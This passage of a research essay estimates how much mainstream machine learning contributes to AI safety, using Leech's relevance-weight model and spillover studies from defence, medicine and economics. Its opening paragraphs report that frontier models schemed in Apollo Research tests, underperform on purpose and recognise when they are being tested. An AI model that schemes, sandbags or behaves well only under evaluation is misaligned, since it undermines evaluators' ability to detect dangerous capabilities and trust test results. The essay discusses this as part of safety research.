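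Deception is harder to test with borrowed methods. Benchmarks and exams mostly rely on the test-taker trying to do well. A model that is hiding its aims might do badly on purpose, or behave well only because it has recognised a test. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, tested six frontier models in situations where deceiving people would help the model reach a goal, and reported in December 2024 that five of them schemed in at least one situation. In September 2025 it worked with OpenAI on training that reduced hidden actions about thirtyfold but didn't eliminate them.

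Evaluators now also test whether models can detect that they are being tested. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic examined it with an interpretability method that turns a model's activations into readable text. The company found signs that the model detected a test in 16 to 26% of benchmark transcripts, but in under 1% of ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected. This ability weakens evidence from every other kind of evaluation, including those that mainstream researchers designed.

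### Which stages needed people aiming at safety

The table compares the history of RLHF with that of the time horizon.

| Stage | RLHF | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | Paired comparisons, from 1952 | Item response theory, from research on exams |
| First versions of the idea | TAMER and academic work on preferences | Forecasts and essays by people concerned about AI risk |
| Engineering | Algorithms and simulated environments from mainstream research | Mainstream and commercial agent software, with harnesses from METR and the UK government |
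| Making it work on leading systems | Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind with a safety motive | METR |
| Later improvements | Mostly companies and academics | METR and academic statisticians |

Mainstream research supplied the statistics for both RLHF and the time horizon, as it did for sparse autoencoders. Safety researchers contributed more to the time horizon, since they also came up with the idea and paid for the data. With RLHF, they joined an academic field that was already moving in that direction and sped up the development of a method that companies would have wanted anyway. Without them, it would perhaps have arrived one to three years later.

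Tests for deception would probably have taken longer to appear. A company that sells a chatbot has good reasons to check whether customers like its answers, but little reason to look for a model that behaves well only while someone is watching, at least until one already in use causes trouble. Of the tools described here, these tests are the most likely to have needed people who were deliberately looking for the problem, and papers on scheming and deception are still rare at the main conferences.

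## Weighting mainstream work by how much it helps

Some mainstream research, such as work on linear probes, has helped safety teams a great deal, while other research, such as much of the literature on saliency maps, has hardly helped them. Anyone who adds mainstream people or papers to a count of AI safety work therefore needs a relevance weight, w, which is the safety value of one unit of mainstream work divided by the safety value of one unit of direct effort. If w is 0.2, five person-years of mainstream work are worth as much as one person-year of direct effort.

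Nobody has measured w for AI safety. Leech proposed a figure in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, and the people who replied to him disagreed about it by a factor of more than ten.

### Leech's model

Leech began with a rough estimate that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists were working on AI. He then used four proportions to work out how much of their research was relevant to controlling AGI:

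- C is the share of academic AI work that goes into capabilities.
- S is the share that goes into short-term safety, meaning the safety of present-day systems.
- CS is the share of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety. (It is a single symbol, not C times S.)
- SL is the share of short-term safety work that overlaps with long-term safety, meaning the control of AGI.

The relevant share of all academic AI work, SR, is then

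SR = C × CS × SL + S × SL

The first product covers capabilities research that makes present-day systems safer and will also help with AGI. The second covers short-term safety research that will help with AGI. Leech multiplied SR by the number of academics and applied an 80% discount, so each relevant academic counted as a fifth of a direct researcher.

Here is an example with illustrative values. Suppose that C is 0.8, S is 0.05, CS is 0.05 and SL is 0.2, and that there are 90,000 academics:

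SR = 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.008 + 0.01 = 0.018

90,000 × 0.018 = 1,620 relevant people

1,620 × 0.2 = 324 direct researchers

For comparison, Leech noted that an annual review of the safety field covered about 110 researchers who published in 2019. He also counted 94 people who had posted since late 2018 on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research, and knew of 37 of them who worked on safety full-time. In the example, academics therefore contribute about three times as much as the self-described field. Leech claimed only that their contribution was at least of the same order of magnitude.

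He meant the 80% discount to be harsh. It reflects common complaints that academics lose time to paperwork, publish too fast, conform too much and mention only the good effects of their work. He gave them no credit for advantages such as government funding, influence on policy and more senior people who can train juniors. He also left out industry, which at the time published about a tenth as many AI papers as academia.

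The discount applies only to the 1,620 people who remain after the relevance filter. Averaged over all 90,000 academics, the weight is 0.018 × 0.2, or 0.0036. Someone who puts w at 20% may therefore agree completely with someone who puts it at 0.4%, if they have different groups in mind. If a weight already allows for irrelevant work, applying it after a relevance filter would discount for irrelevance twice.

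The size of the field makes little difference to the result. With 84,000 academics the example gives 302 direct researchers, and with 103,000 it gives 371. The proportions matter much more because they are multiplied together. Suppose S, CS, SL and w could each be up to three times too high or too low. If all four are too high by that much, the true answer is 12 direct researchers, and if all four are too low by that much, it is 8,748. Independent errors would partly cancel, but the plausible range would still be about 60 to 1,800.

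Leech warned readers not to trust his model's averages. His range for the academic contribution was very wide, though even with conservative inputs he couldn't quite get the low end down to zero. He later thought the post's numbers were wrong but its argument was sound.

The formula has gaps as well as uncertain inputs. It leaves out capabilities research that helps with AGI without making present-day systems safer, and work outside computer science, such as the neuroscience behind sparse autoencoders. It also overcounts some researchers, since a professor who spends half the week teaching counts as full-time.

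### How large should the discount be?

Shlegeris thought there was about a 30% chance that Leech was roughly right about the relative contributions, but he thought it more likely that academic work deserved a bigger discount. He suggested estimating the total value of each side's work and deriving the discount from that. He guessed that the self-described safety field did roughly 70% of the work, weighted by value.

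If 100 direct researchers supply 70% of the value, the total value equals the work of 143 direct researchers, and everyone else supplies the equivalent of 43. Each of the 1,620 relevant academics in the example then counts as 0.026 of a direct researcher, a discount of about 97%. If only 500 academics were relevant, each would count as 0.086, a discount of 91%. The total is 1.43 times the direct effort in both cases, so anyone who mainly wants the total can skip the proportions and the discount.

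But a single guess about the total is hard to check, and a safety researcher is likely to remember the safety field's results better than academia's. Shlegeris's estimate also seems to be about the past, since he compared what the two sides had contributed over the previous ten years. The direct field was even smaller for most of that decade. If there were more than sixteen relevant academics for each direct researcher over the whole decade, his 70% implies a discount above 97%.

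Leech's own examples allow a similar estimate. Leech lists nine academic contributions from about two decades and two safety results from 2019: a report that pictures advanced AI as a collection of specialised services and a paper on trained systems that develop goals of their own. If all eleven were equally valuable and the lists were complete, 1,620 academics would have produced 0.45 contributions a year and 100 direct researchers 2. The weight would be (0.45 ÷ 1,620) ÷ (2 ÷ 100), or about 0.014. If Leech had thought of only a tenth of the academic contributions, the weight would be 0.14.

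Leech agreed that weighting by value was better than counting heads, which he had done because it was relatively easy. He asked whether anyone knew of a review of contributions to alignment. He had found nine academic examples despite what he called his shallow knowledge of AI, so he expected there to be many more. He also thought he and Shlegeris might disagree about how well general research skills carry over to alignment, since he had assumed they do so fairly well. Shlegeris had the impression that most people doing safety research in academia had advisers who didn't have very smart thoughts about long-term alignment.

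Another commenter agreed with Shlegeris, accepting that capabilities research overlaps with short-term safety, and short-term safety with long-term safety, but saying they would be surprised if most of the research areas Leech listed mattered much for AGI. Leech took the list from a survey of research directions by Andrew Critch and David Krueger. It included parts of algorithmic fairness and the problem of safely handing control between people and machines.

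A few months later, Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020) scored research areas on how much they help to prevent an existential catastrophe. It gave 1 out of 10 to out-of-distribution robustness, which aims to keep a system working on inputs unlike its training data, and 3 out of 10 to agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason and decide. Critch described the scores as entirely subjective. They suggest that a single weight for all mainstream research is too crude, but they aren't values of w, because they don't compare mainstream work with direct work.

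Critics also disagreed about how much less useful research is when the researchers don't have catastrophic risk in mind. One commenter signed as Vojta and is probably the Vojta Kovařík whom Leech thanks for comments. He thought that someone working on a relevant topic without knowing that AI could pose an existential risk might have only 10% less impact, but he wouldn't have been too surprised by 98% less. With these reductions, the 1,620 academics would count as 1,458 or 32 direct researchers.

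Vojta argued from the pessimistic figure that if academics lose 98% of their impact because they have other aims, persuading them to aim at the right problem would be extremely valuable. Ten academics who went from a weight of 0.02 to 1 would add as much as 9.8 new direct researchers. This assumes that they lack only the right aim, which Shlegeris's remark about advisers gives some reason to doubt.

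People who know the same interpretability research can give it very different weights. In the comments on *The role of academia in AI Safety*, one person argued that Olah and his collaborators at companies had made a disproportionate share of the progress on mechanistic interpretability. The author replied that the most important advances in interpretability as a whole, such as SHAP and LIME, came from academia. These widely used methods estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a model's answer, but they don't show how the model computes that answer. Someone who wants to know which inputs mattered will therefore give this literature much more weight than someone who wants to find a hidden goal inside the model.

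The weight also depends on how much time is left before AGI. Leech wrote that his conclusions were extremely sensitive to when people expect it. If AGI is very close, he thought, people should do something other than work their way up through academia. If it is 100 years away, even someone with a low opinion of academia can expect academia to have a substantial impact. One participant in the discussion of academia's role thought academics might take 100 years to solve alignment when the world needed it solved in 10. Work that arrives too late to affect how people build dangerous systems has a weight of zero, however good it is. The deadline matters less for tools that already exist, because safety researchers can use them straight away.

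### If near-term and long-term problems differ in kind

A discount of 80% or 97% implies that each piece of adjacent work helps a little. Leech pointed out that this would be wrong if short-term and long-term safety were two separate classes of problem and work on one had a negligible effect on the other. SL would then be near zero, and so would the academic contribution, however many academics there were.

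*A tale of two research communities* (University of York, 2020) distinguishes safety engineers, who have long worked on assuring the safety of real-world autonomous systems, from a newer community concerned with transformative AI. Publishing habits help keep the two groups apart. A commenter on *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* wrote that it is hard to get a paper into a serious AI venue unless it shows that something works or uses theory to explain a known phenomenon. The commenter therefore expected most new academic money to go to problems like stopping a chatbot from explaining how to make bombs, and couldn't imagine a doctoral student publishing enough on aligning a fully autonomous agent with the interests of all humans.

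However, another participant in that discussion thought that getting AI agents to robustly do what their trainers want would be a huge win, and that it might be easier to give an AI the right values once developers could give it any reasonable values. On this view, some of the work that academics find easy to publish also addresses part of the long-term problem.

A stronger argument for separate classes is that AGI may work quite differently from present-day machine learning. A commenter on *The role of academia in AI Safety* believed this, and concluded that work on aligning current systems wouldn't be that useful. The commenter thought the field needed breakthroughs, and that a few researchers with a very deep understanding were more likely to make them than a large number of excellent ones. The author replied that the same reasoning would mean dismissing Olah's interpretability research.

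The weight w is a ratio, and much direct effort now consists of experiments on current systems. If such experiments teach us little about AGI, direct work loses most of its value along with mainstream work. The argument would therefore lower the value of mainstream research relative to theoretical alignment work, but not necessarily relative to the safety field as a whole.

The spread of RLHF from Atari games to today's language models is evidence against a complete separation between mainstream and safety research. But RLHF may fail with a model that hides its aims, so mainstream work seems to deserve moderate weight for some safety problems and almost none for others.

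In that case an average weight can be misleading. In a made-up example, 50 direct researchers work on reliability and 50 on deception. Another 1,500 academics do relevant work on reliability, with a weight of 0.2, and 120 do relevant work on deception, with a weight of 0.05. The total effort on reliability is equivalent to 350 direct researchers, seven times the direct count. The total on deception is equivalent to 56, barely more than the direct count. For the two problems combined, the total is about four times the direct count, which is too low for reliability and too high for deception. Leech agreed that it would be good to divide the problem up this way, but he was already nervous about how many adjustable numbers his model had.

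Another commenter suggested separating research that improves the wider field from research on a specific problem. General models, tools and good practices make every problem in the field easier, including alignment. But as the field branches out, a smaller share of its research is close to any one problem, and each problem still needs dedicated work at the end. The commenter therefore expected that past AI research had contributed a lot to alignment, and that future research would contribute less per unit unless alignment became a focus of the field. The origins of sparse autoencoders fit this description.

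The same commenter thought that only the engineers who build AGI might understand how to make it safe, just as the Wright brothers could have said little about the safety of a modern jet. If so, academic work should get a low weight, but so should the work of safety organisations that have no access to the most advanced systems.

When it is unclear whether the problems differ in kind, it is better to work out the value of the next researcher separately for each weight and then average those values. Averaging the weights first exaggerates how crowded the field is likely to be. Suppose w is equally likely to be 0.2, which makes the total 424 in the earlier example, or zero, which leaves only the 100 direct researchers. Averaging the weights gives a total of 262. Under logarithmic returns, the value of the next researcher is proportional to 1/424 in one case and 1/100 in the other, and the average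 of those two values corresponds to a total of 162.

### Weighting the conference papers of 2026

The conference count described earlier provides more recent data than Leech had, and it measures research output instead of people. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with available full text, treat the 150 connected to a tracked organisation, programme or funder as direct effort and the other 804 as mainstream work:

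total ÷ direct = (150 + 804w) ÷ 150

If an outside paper is worth as much as a connected one, w is 1 and the total is 6.4 times the direct count. The total falls to 2.1 times the direct count with Leech's weight of 0.2, and to 1.2 times with a weight of 0.03, which is close to what Shlegeris's guess implies.

Many of the 804 papers cover topics that safety teams also work on, such as interpretability and red-teaming, and some of their authors have a safety motive but no connection to the tracked organisations. Leech and Shlegeris were judging academics in adjacent fields, so their weights are probably too low for these papers. The ratios may still be too high for effort as a whole, because the direct count of 150 excludes work published outside conferences, where safety organisations publish much of theirs.

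The same conferences accepted another 10,980 papers in 2026 that the classifier did not label as safety research. They include work on fairness and ordinary reliability, and much capabilities research. A typical one does very little for safety, but there are 73 of them for every connected safety paper. At a weight of 1% each, they add the equivalent of 110 direct papers, and at 0.2% they add 22. The table shows the total as a multiple of the direct count.

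| Weight on the 804 outside safety papers | Those papers only | With the other 10,980 at 0.2% | With the other 10,980 at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.03 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |

In the bottom row, the 804 outside safety papers add only as much as 24 direct safety papers. If the other papers have a weight of 1%, they add more than four times as much, although nobody would call them safety research. The estimate then depends mostly on whether the typical machine learning paper counts as 1/100 or 1/500 of a direct safety paper. Intuition doesn't help us choose between these values, since both feel like almost nothing.

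A low average can also come from a few very valuable papers. In the discussion of academia's growing role, one commenter expected most academic safety research to do nothing to prevent extinction, but thought 0.05% of it could be critical because academia is so large. At that rate, the 804 outside safety papers would contain less than half a critical paper. If the rate also held for the other 10,980 papers, which goes further than the commenter did, they would include five or six critical ones. Those would add the equivalent of 110 direct papers if each were worth 20, and 22 if each were worth four.

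Even without settling these numbers, we can estimate roughly how much more or less crowded safety is than the count of direct papers suggests. Every entry in the table is above 1 and none is above 7.1, so for these weights that count is too low, but by less than a factor of ten. We need better evidence about w to tell whether it is off by a fifth or by a factor of six.

### How to find better weights

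Leech said his model could be extremely useful if somebody replaced the headcount with any proxy for productivity on the real problem. Safety researchers could provide such a proxy by rating papers without knowing who wrote them. The organiser would draw a random sample of papers, remove names, affiliations and acknowledgements, and ask how much each paper helps with a stated safety problem. Blinding won't be perfect, because raters will recognise well-known papers and the field's vocabulary, but it would make them less likely to judge work by its brand. The raters should include academics as well as staff of safety organisations.

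The sample has to include direct papers too. Even if nearly all outside papers are useless for safety, w may not be low, because many direct papers may be useless as well. Suppose that 1 in 50 outside papers and 1 in 10 direct papers change how other safety researchers work, that these papers are equally valuable, and that the rest contribute nothing to safety. Then w is 0.2, even though 98% of the outside papers are useless.

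Raters often find it easier to compare two papers than to score one. The Bradley–Terry formula used in RLHF can turn such comparisons into a ranking, but it only reflects how often raters prefer one paper to another, so a paper that 90% of raters prefer may be slightly better or a hundred times better. To get a weight, the organiser would also have to ask raters how many outside papers they would give up to keep one typical direct paper.

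Random samples work poorly for estimating very small weights. Suppose a useful paper from the large pool is worth as much as a direct paper and the rest are worth nothing, so that w is the share of useful papers. A sample of 100 has an 82% chance of containing no useful papers if the true share is 0.2%, and a 37% chance if it is 1%. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 2 useful papers at 0.2% and about 10 at 1%, which is enough to tell the two shares apart most of the time. If the value lies in one critical paper out of every 2,000, even a sample of 1,000 will probably miss it.

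Citation tracing works better for rare papers because it starts from research that safety teams used. An evaluator could choose 50 direct papers and ask the team behind each one to name the five earlier works that saved it the most time. Suppose 100 of the 250 answers are direct papers and 150 are mainstream ones, and the mainstream literature is 50 times as large as the direct literature. Mainstream papers get more of the credit in total, but the average one is worth only 0.03 times as much as the average direct paper, which is (150 ÷ 50) ÷ 100. The method favours old work, so it weights past research more reliably than this year's papers.

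The review of alignment contributions that Leech asked for would test Shlegeris's 70% more directly. He had in mind something like the Median insights collection, which lists ideas behind progress in AI. Reviewers could agree on the 30 results that have done most for safety, then divide the credit for each between direct and mainstream work according to how much later the result would have arrived without each. If mainstream work received credit equal to 9 of the 30 results, its share would be 30%, the same as on Shlegeris's guess. Other people could then dispute particular results instead of an overall impression. If only safety organisations compile the list, it will probably contain too many of their own results.

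These methods could also save researchers time. The commenter who thought that 0.05% of academic safety research might be critical wanted the safety community to build better ways of finding those few papers. A team that found them could skip the rest of the literature, whatever its average weight. But estimating the size of the effort stock requires that average, and until somebody measures it for AI safety, the best available check is how much other sciences have gained from outside research.

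## What other sciences show about outside help

In the 1960s the US Department of Defense wanted to know whether the research it paid for had improved its weapons, and how much useful research came from elsewhere. *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) describes how teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 recent systems, including the Polaris missile, a howitzer and a transport aircraft. They looked for science and technology that older equipment for the same job had not used, then traced each advance back to the people responsible. They counted each step, from having an idea to first showing that it could work, as one event.

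The teams documented 710 events and classified 91% as technology and 9% as science. Nearly all of the science was research directed at a practical problem. Only about 0.2% of the events, or one or two, were undirected research, which people do to expand knowledge with no particular use in mind.

*Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) found almost the opposite. It covers five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic materials for computer memory, and a chemistry technique for studying trapped molecules. According to a comparison of the two studies in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019), about 70% of the events in TRACES were "non-mission" research, which is roughly what Hindsight called undirected.

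### Why the two studies disagreed

Hindsight counted only events since 1945, so it looked back about 20 years. TRACES went back as far as the 1850s, and its non-mission events were most common 20 to 30 years before the innovation. Hindsight's cutoff would have removed most of them. Suppose an innovation depends on 100 events, 70 of them non-mission. If 60 of those 70 and 5 of the other 30 happened before the cutoff, a study that starts at the cutoff finds 10 non-mission events out of 35, or 29%.

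This is still far above 0.2%, so the window can't fully explain the difference. Hindsight also didn't count knowledge that the older weapon had already used, however much the new one depended on it. The choice of cases mattered too, because two of the five TRACES innovations are research tools, which were likely to build on earlier science, while a new weapon combines many engineering improvements.

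The two studies also classified events differently. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, Hindsight counted developing a new material or demonstrating a new concept as technology, while TRACES could count either as non-mission research. Hindsight classified all eight events in the history of the transistor as directed because they happened at Bell Telephone Laboratories, a company laboratory with practical aims. It also gave every event the same weight, so a step towards the transistor counted the same as a minor improvement to a torpedo.

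Each result suited the agency behind it. The Department of Defense funds research with a mission, while the National Science Foundation, which commissioned TRACES, mostly funds research without one. However, a longer window isn't automatically better. According to an article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, the role of basic science may decline as a technology matures. If so, finding a large contribution from basic science would require longer and longer windows.

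Hindsight is the better guide to what recent research adds to existing knowledge, while TRACES is the better guide to what the whole stock of knowledge contains. The choice of how far back to look also affects the history of interpretability tools. A 20-year window ending in 2023 would leave out the 1996 work on photographs that sparse autoencoders descend from.

*Project Hindsight* warns against using its figures to judge the value of all earlier science. It says that people who knew no wave mechanics probably could not have invented the transistor. The engineers mostly learned older science from their degrees and from handbooks, which a search for events does not pick up. Similarly, a safety researcher who learned machine learning in an ordinary doctoral programme has benefited from mainstream research but may not cite any of it.

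### What Hindsight implies for the relevance weight

Mainstream machine learning counts as outside research because safety is not one of its goals, but it has plenty of other practical goals, so it is not undirected. Hindsight's funding figures are therefore more useful here than its figure for undirected science.

The Department of Defense spent about $10 billion on science and technology between 1945 and 1963. Industry and other government agencies spent about $6 billion in the same areas. If both kinds of spending had been equally useful to the department, nearly 40% of the knowledge in its weapons would have come from the $6 billion. Hindsight found that 95% came from work that the department had supported directly or indirectly. Treating defence spending as direct effort gives

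w = (5 ÷ 6) ÷ (95 ÷ 10) ≈ 0.09

This is probably too low. The 95% includes work that defence contractors paid for themselves, and some of their money may be in the $6 billion. The department directly funded about 85% of the new knowledge. If everything else counts as outside work, w is (15 ÷ 6) ÷ (85 ÷ 10), or about 0.29. Defence staff also led the teams, and they may have found it easier to trace their own department's work.

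A weight between 0.09 and 0.29 applies to outside work in the same technical areas. Hindsight also found that the people who did the useful work usually knew what the department needed. More than 85% of the technological events happened after a group working on an application had defined the problem. This supports Shlegeris's view that aiming at a problem matters a lot, at least when engineers can describe the problem clearly.

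### Heart and lung medicine

Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps did a similar study of medicine in *Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science* (1976). They asked doctors to vote for the most important recent advances in treating heart and lung disease, and settled on ten, including heart surgery and drugs for high blood pressure. With specialists' help, they examined about 4,000 papers and chose 529 that had been essential to these advances.

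They found that 41% of the key papers were not clinically oriented, meaning that their authors had expressed no interest in disease. A paper counted as clinical if it mentioned diagnosis or treatment even briefly, so the 41% excludes papers that mentioned medicine only in passing. However, a different panel might have chosen other advances or papers.

Jonathan Grant, Liz Green and Barbara Mason tried to repeat the exercise in 2003 for the intensive care of newborn babies. They concluded that the method was not repeatable, reliable or valid. Their own analysis of publications suggested that between 2% and 21% of the research behind the advances was basic, whereas Comroe and Dripps had classed about 62% of their key papers as basic. The change of specialty may explain part of the gap, but a method that depends so heavily on expert choice can't support a precise figure.

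Even a reliable share would not give a relevance weight, because Comroe and Dripps started from successes, and the weight also depends on how many papers of each kind were published. Their figures imply 217 key papers without a clinical aim and 312 with one. The average non-clinical paper was worth 0.35 of a clinical one if the non-clinical literature was twice as large as the clinical literature, and 0.035 if it was twenty times as large.

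### Lucky research areas at NIH

A study that starts with funding and follows it forward avoids this problem because it includes the grants that produced nothing. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) links 153,076 NIH grants, awarded between 1980 and 2005, to papers that acknowledged them and then to patents that cited those papers.

Promising areas attract both public money and private companies, so patents might follow grants even if the grants achieved nothing. Azoulay and colleagues got around this problem by using a quirk of NIH's rules. Committees organised by scientific topic score the applications, but institutes organised mostly by disease fund them. Each institute ranks its applications by how well they placed within the committees that scored them, then funds them in that order until the money runs out.

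Applications just above and just below the cutoff are about equally good, so an area can get more money than expected by luck. In a simplified example from the study, every grant is worth $2 million, and cell signalling and tumour physiology each have five cancer applications close to the cutoff. On average, half should succeed, so each area's expected funding is $5 million. Cell signalling gets two grants, worth $4 million, and tumour physiology gets three, worth $6 million, although their applications had the same average scores. Azoulay and colleagues used such windfalls, with further controls for quality, to estimate what extra funding achieves.

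An additional $10 million in NIH funding produced about 2.7 more patents by private companies. The estimate includes patents in the same research area that cite no NIH work, so it allows for the possibility that public money merely replaced private research. It is not very stable. Azoulay and colleagues had put it at 2.3 in a 2015 working paper, and NBER's summary of their work, *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting* (2015), gives 3.1.

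Half of the resulting patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for. Earlier researchers who looked for benefits only within the funded disease therefore missed about half of the effect.

An outside share of one half is compatible with a small relevance weight. The grants came from 17 institutes. Suppose that all 17 had the same budget, and that the outside half of each one's patents was split equally among the other 16. A dollar from another institute would then be worth a sixteenth as much to a given disease as a dollar from its own, so w would be about 0.06. Together, though, the 16 other institutes would add as much as the disease's own institute.

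Patents are a limited measure of success. About 43% of the grants led to a paper cited in a patent, but even after 20 years fewer than 5% had led to a paper cited in a patent for an approved drug. Patent citations also don't capture what companies learn by hiring NIH-trained scientists or talking to them at conferences.

Dividing the credit is also difficult. Azoulay and colleagues find that the average research area gets credit for 12.8 patents if each patent is split equally among all the areas linked to it, which treats the areas as substitutes. The figure is 102 if every area gets full credit, which treats them as complements that were all essential. The same choice makes it hard to divide credit for sparse autoencoders.

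### Measuring closeness between fields

Economists often estimate spillovers without tracing individual ideas. They add up all the research that might help a company, giving more weight to research in similar technologies. The total is the company's spillover pool. Adam Jaffe introduced the standard measure of similarity in 1986. It compares the shares of two companies' patents that fall into each technology class:

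closeness of i and j = Σ fᵢₖfⱼₖ / (√Σ fᵢₖ² × √Σ fⱼₖ²)

Here fᵢₖ is the share of company i's patents in class k, and each sum runs over all classes. The result is 1 if the two companies have identical shares and 0 if they have no class in common. Company i's spillover pool is the sum of every other company's research spending, each weighted by that company's closeness to i.

Suppose company A has 80% of its patents in batteries and 20% in sensors, while company B has 60% in sensors and 40% in coatings. Sensors are the only field they share, so the top of the formula is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The bottom is √0.68 × √0.52, or about 0.59, which makes the closeness about 0.2. If B spends $100 million on research, it adds about $20 million to A's pool.

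A closeness of 0.2 does not mean that B's research is worth a fifth as much to A as A's own, so Jaffe had to test whether companies with larger pools did better. He found that they got more patents per dollar of their own research, and that companies with large research programmes gained the most. Companies with small programmes tended to lose profits when their neighbours did more research.

Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen separated these effects in 2013. They measured how similar about 700 American companies were in technology and, separately, how much they competed for the same customers. To isolate the effect of research, they used changes in tax incentives that made research cheaper for some companies than others. Extra research earned a return of about 21% for the company that paid for it and about 55% for the economy as a whole. Smaller companies tended to work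 in technological niches, so their research helped others less.

The difference of 34 percentage points is larger than the company's own return, but many other companies share it. If all 700 benefited equally, each would gain about 0.05 points, or 0.2% of the original company's return. The relevance weight would therefore be about 0.002 for an average pair of companies, and higher for companies with similar technologies.

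To apply Jaffe's formula to AI safety, researchers could replace patent classes with the topics of papers or of the works they cite. This would quickly identify mainstream fields worth sampling. But the formula gives the same closeness in both directions, although one field may rely heavily on another's research and contribute little in return. It also doesn't distinguish research that makes AI safer from research on the same topic that makes it more dangerous.

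### Which figures transfer to AI safety

The fourth column of the table shows total progress as a multiple of what direct work contributed, so that the five studies can be compared. The NIH and company figures use the simplifying assumptions above.

| Study | What counts as outside work | Outside share | Total ÷ direct | Implied w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight | Research that the defence department did not support | 5–15% | 1.1–1.2 | 0.09–0.29 |
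| Comroe and Dripps | Papers without a clinical aim | 41% | 1.7 | Unknown |
| Azoulay and colleagues | Grants for other diseases | 50% | 2 | 0.06 |
| Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen | Research by other companies | About 60% | 2.6 | 0.002 |
| TRACES | Non-mission research | 70% | 3.3 | Unknown |

The weights differ by a factor of more than 100, mostly because some outside pools are much broader than others. Hindsight's $6 billion went to the same technical areas as the defence money, whereas the 700 companies included many with nothing in common. A weight borrowed for AI safety should therefore come from a pool about as broad as the one it will be applied to.

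The 804 outside safety papers from the 2026 conferences resemble Hindsight's pool, since they cover the same topics as direct safety work. At weights of 0.09 to 0.29, they add the equivalent of 72 to 233 papers to the 150 direct ones. The other 10,980 papers are more like the economy at large, and at a weight of 0.002 they add another 22. The total is 1.6 to 2.7 times the direct count. This fits Leech's 80% discount better than the much larger one implied by Shlegeris's guess, but missiles and company accounts are weak evidence about machine learning.

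Some of the differences suggest the true figure is lower. An engineer can test whether a missile hits its target, and a doctor can see whether patients survive, but nobody can yet reliably check whether a highly capable model is hiding its aims. Outsiders find it easier to help when they can tell whether their solution works. The NIH data weakly support this. About 15 years after funding, patents had cited research from over 60% of grants for allergy and infectious diseases but only 20% for mental health. Azoulay and colleagues caution that such gaps also reflect the type of research each institute funds and how easy it is to innovate in each area.

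Spillovers can also be slow. In Project Hindsight, directed basic research took about nine years to be used in a weapon, and some undirected research took 20 or more. Machine learning moves faster, but even nine years would be too long if AGI is close.

But the methods behind some of these figures miss a lot of outside help, such as training and tools already in use. Mainstream machine learning trained most of the people who now work on technical AI safety and supplied nearly all of their software, so leaving them out matters at least as much for AI safety as it did for weapons.

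The historical studies also measure average contributions over decades, which may differ from what the next mainstream paper will add. The NIH method comes closer to measuring the effect of additional work, and researchers could adapt it if they found a funder that scores machine learning proposals and awards grants strictly in order of score. They could then compare topics whose proposals happened to land just above the cutoff with topics whose proposals landed just below it, and count how many later safety papers built on each. To turn the result into a relevance weight, they would have to repeat the comparison for grants aimed at safety.

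## Subtracting the harm mainstream work does

The relevance weights discussed so far count only what mainstream research contributes to safety. The same research makes AI systems more capable, which increases the damage they can do if something goes wrong and leaves less time to prepare. Leech admitted in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* that he hadn't thought much about the harms of academic work. He suggested that people interested in short-term problems might crowd out those interested in long-term ones, and that academics might pay too little attention to whether a result is dangerous to publish. He didn't estimate how much academics speed up capabilities.

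### Differential progress

Safety researchers often judge work by differential progress, meaning whether it advances safety more than it advances capabilities. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) points out that the two are much easier to tell apart in ordinary computing, where a program's speed is clearly separate from its security. In AI they overlap. A more capable model makes fewer random mistakes, but it is also more useful to someone who wants to cause harm.

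Most self-described safety work probably passes this test. Safety researchers choose problems that matter for safety, and they are too few to speed up the whole industry much. Most mainstream work probably fails, because researchers and companies are rewarded mainly for better performance. Ordinary language researchers at Google developed the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. At OpenAI, Alec Radford introduced generative pre-training, in which a model learns by predicting text, for reasons unrelated to alignment.

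A safety label doesn't exempt research from scrutiny, however. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety progress, and they describe three ways it happens: work by well-known safety researchers gets the label by association, companies use the label for public relations, and applicants use it to win grants.

### What a lost month costs

To subtract harm from help, we have to measure both in the same unit, and time can serve as that unit. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* counted 999 safety papers at the 2026 conferences, or about 83 a month. If a line of work makes dangerous systems arrive a month sooner, safety researchers lose a month in which they would have written about 83 papers. The work is good for safety overall only if it helps them by more than that.

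The 83 papers vary in value. If about 16% of papers have a connection to a safety organisation or funder and count in full, and the rest count as 0.2 of a direct paper each, the year's 999 papers are worth about 325 direct papers. Losing a month would then mean losing the equivalent of about 27 direct papers.

This gives a rough test of the 10,980 papers from 2026 that were not about safety. If all of a year's progress towards dangerous systems depended on them, those systems would arrive a year later without them. Safety research would therefore lose 325 direct papers, or 0.03 for each non-safety paper. The weights considered earlier for these papers were 0.002 and 0.01, so the average one would do at least three times as much harm as good. If computing power and unpublished work account for two-thirds of the progress, the loss falls to 0.01 per paper, and at the higher weight the average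 paper might do as much good as harm. A safety paper from outside the safety organisations, with a weight of 0.2, still does more good than harm even if it speeds up capabilities as much as the average mainstream paper.

Losing a month probably means losing more safety research than the 2026 figure of 83 papers. That figure leaves out NeurIPS and all reports and blog posts. More importantly, the lost month comes at the end, just before dangerous systems arrive. If the field is four times as large by then, losing the month means losing about 330 papers. Safety work may also be more productive at that stage, because researchers can study systems close to the dangerous ones.

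Speeding up research by a month today may not bring dangerous systems a full month nearer. Paul Christiano, lead author of the 2017 RLHF paper, argues that holding back a useful technique makes people underestimate what AI can do, so they invest less for a while. Once they notice, they catch up quickly, and most of the delay disappears. This is plausible for a technique that others can easily copy, but less convincing for a discovery that nobody else was close to making.

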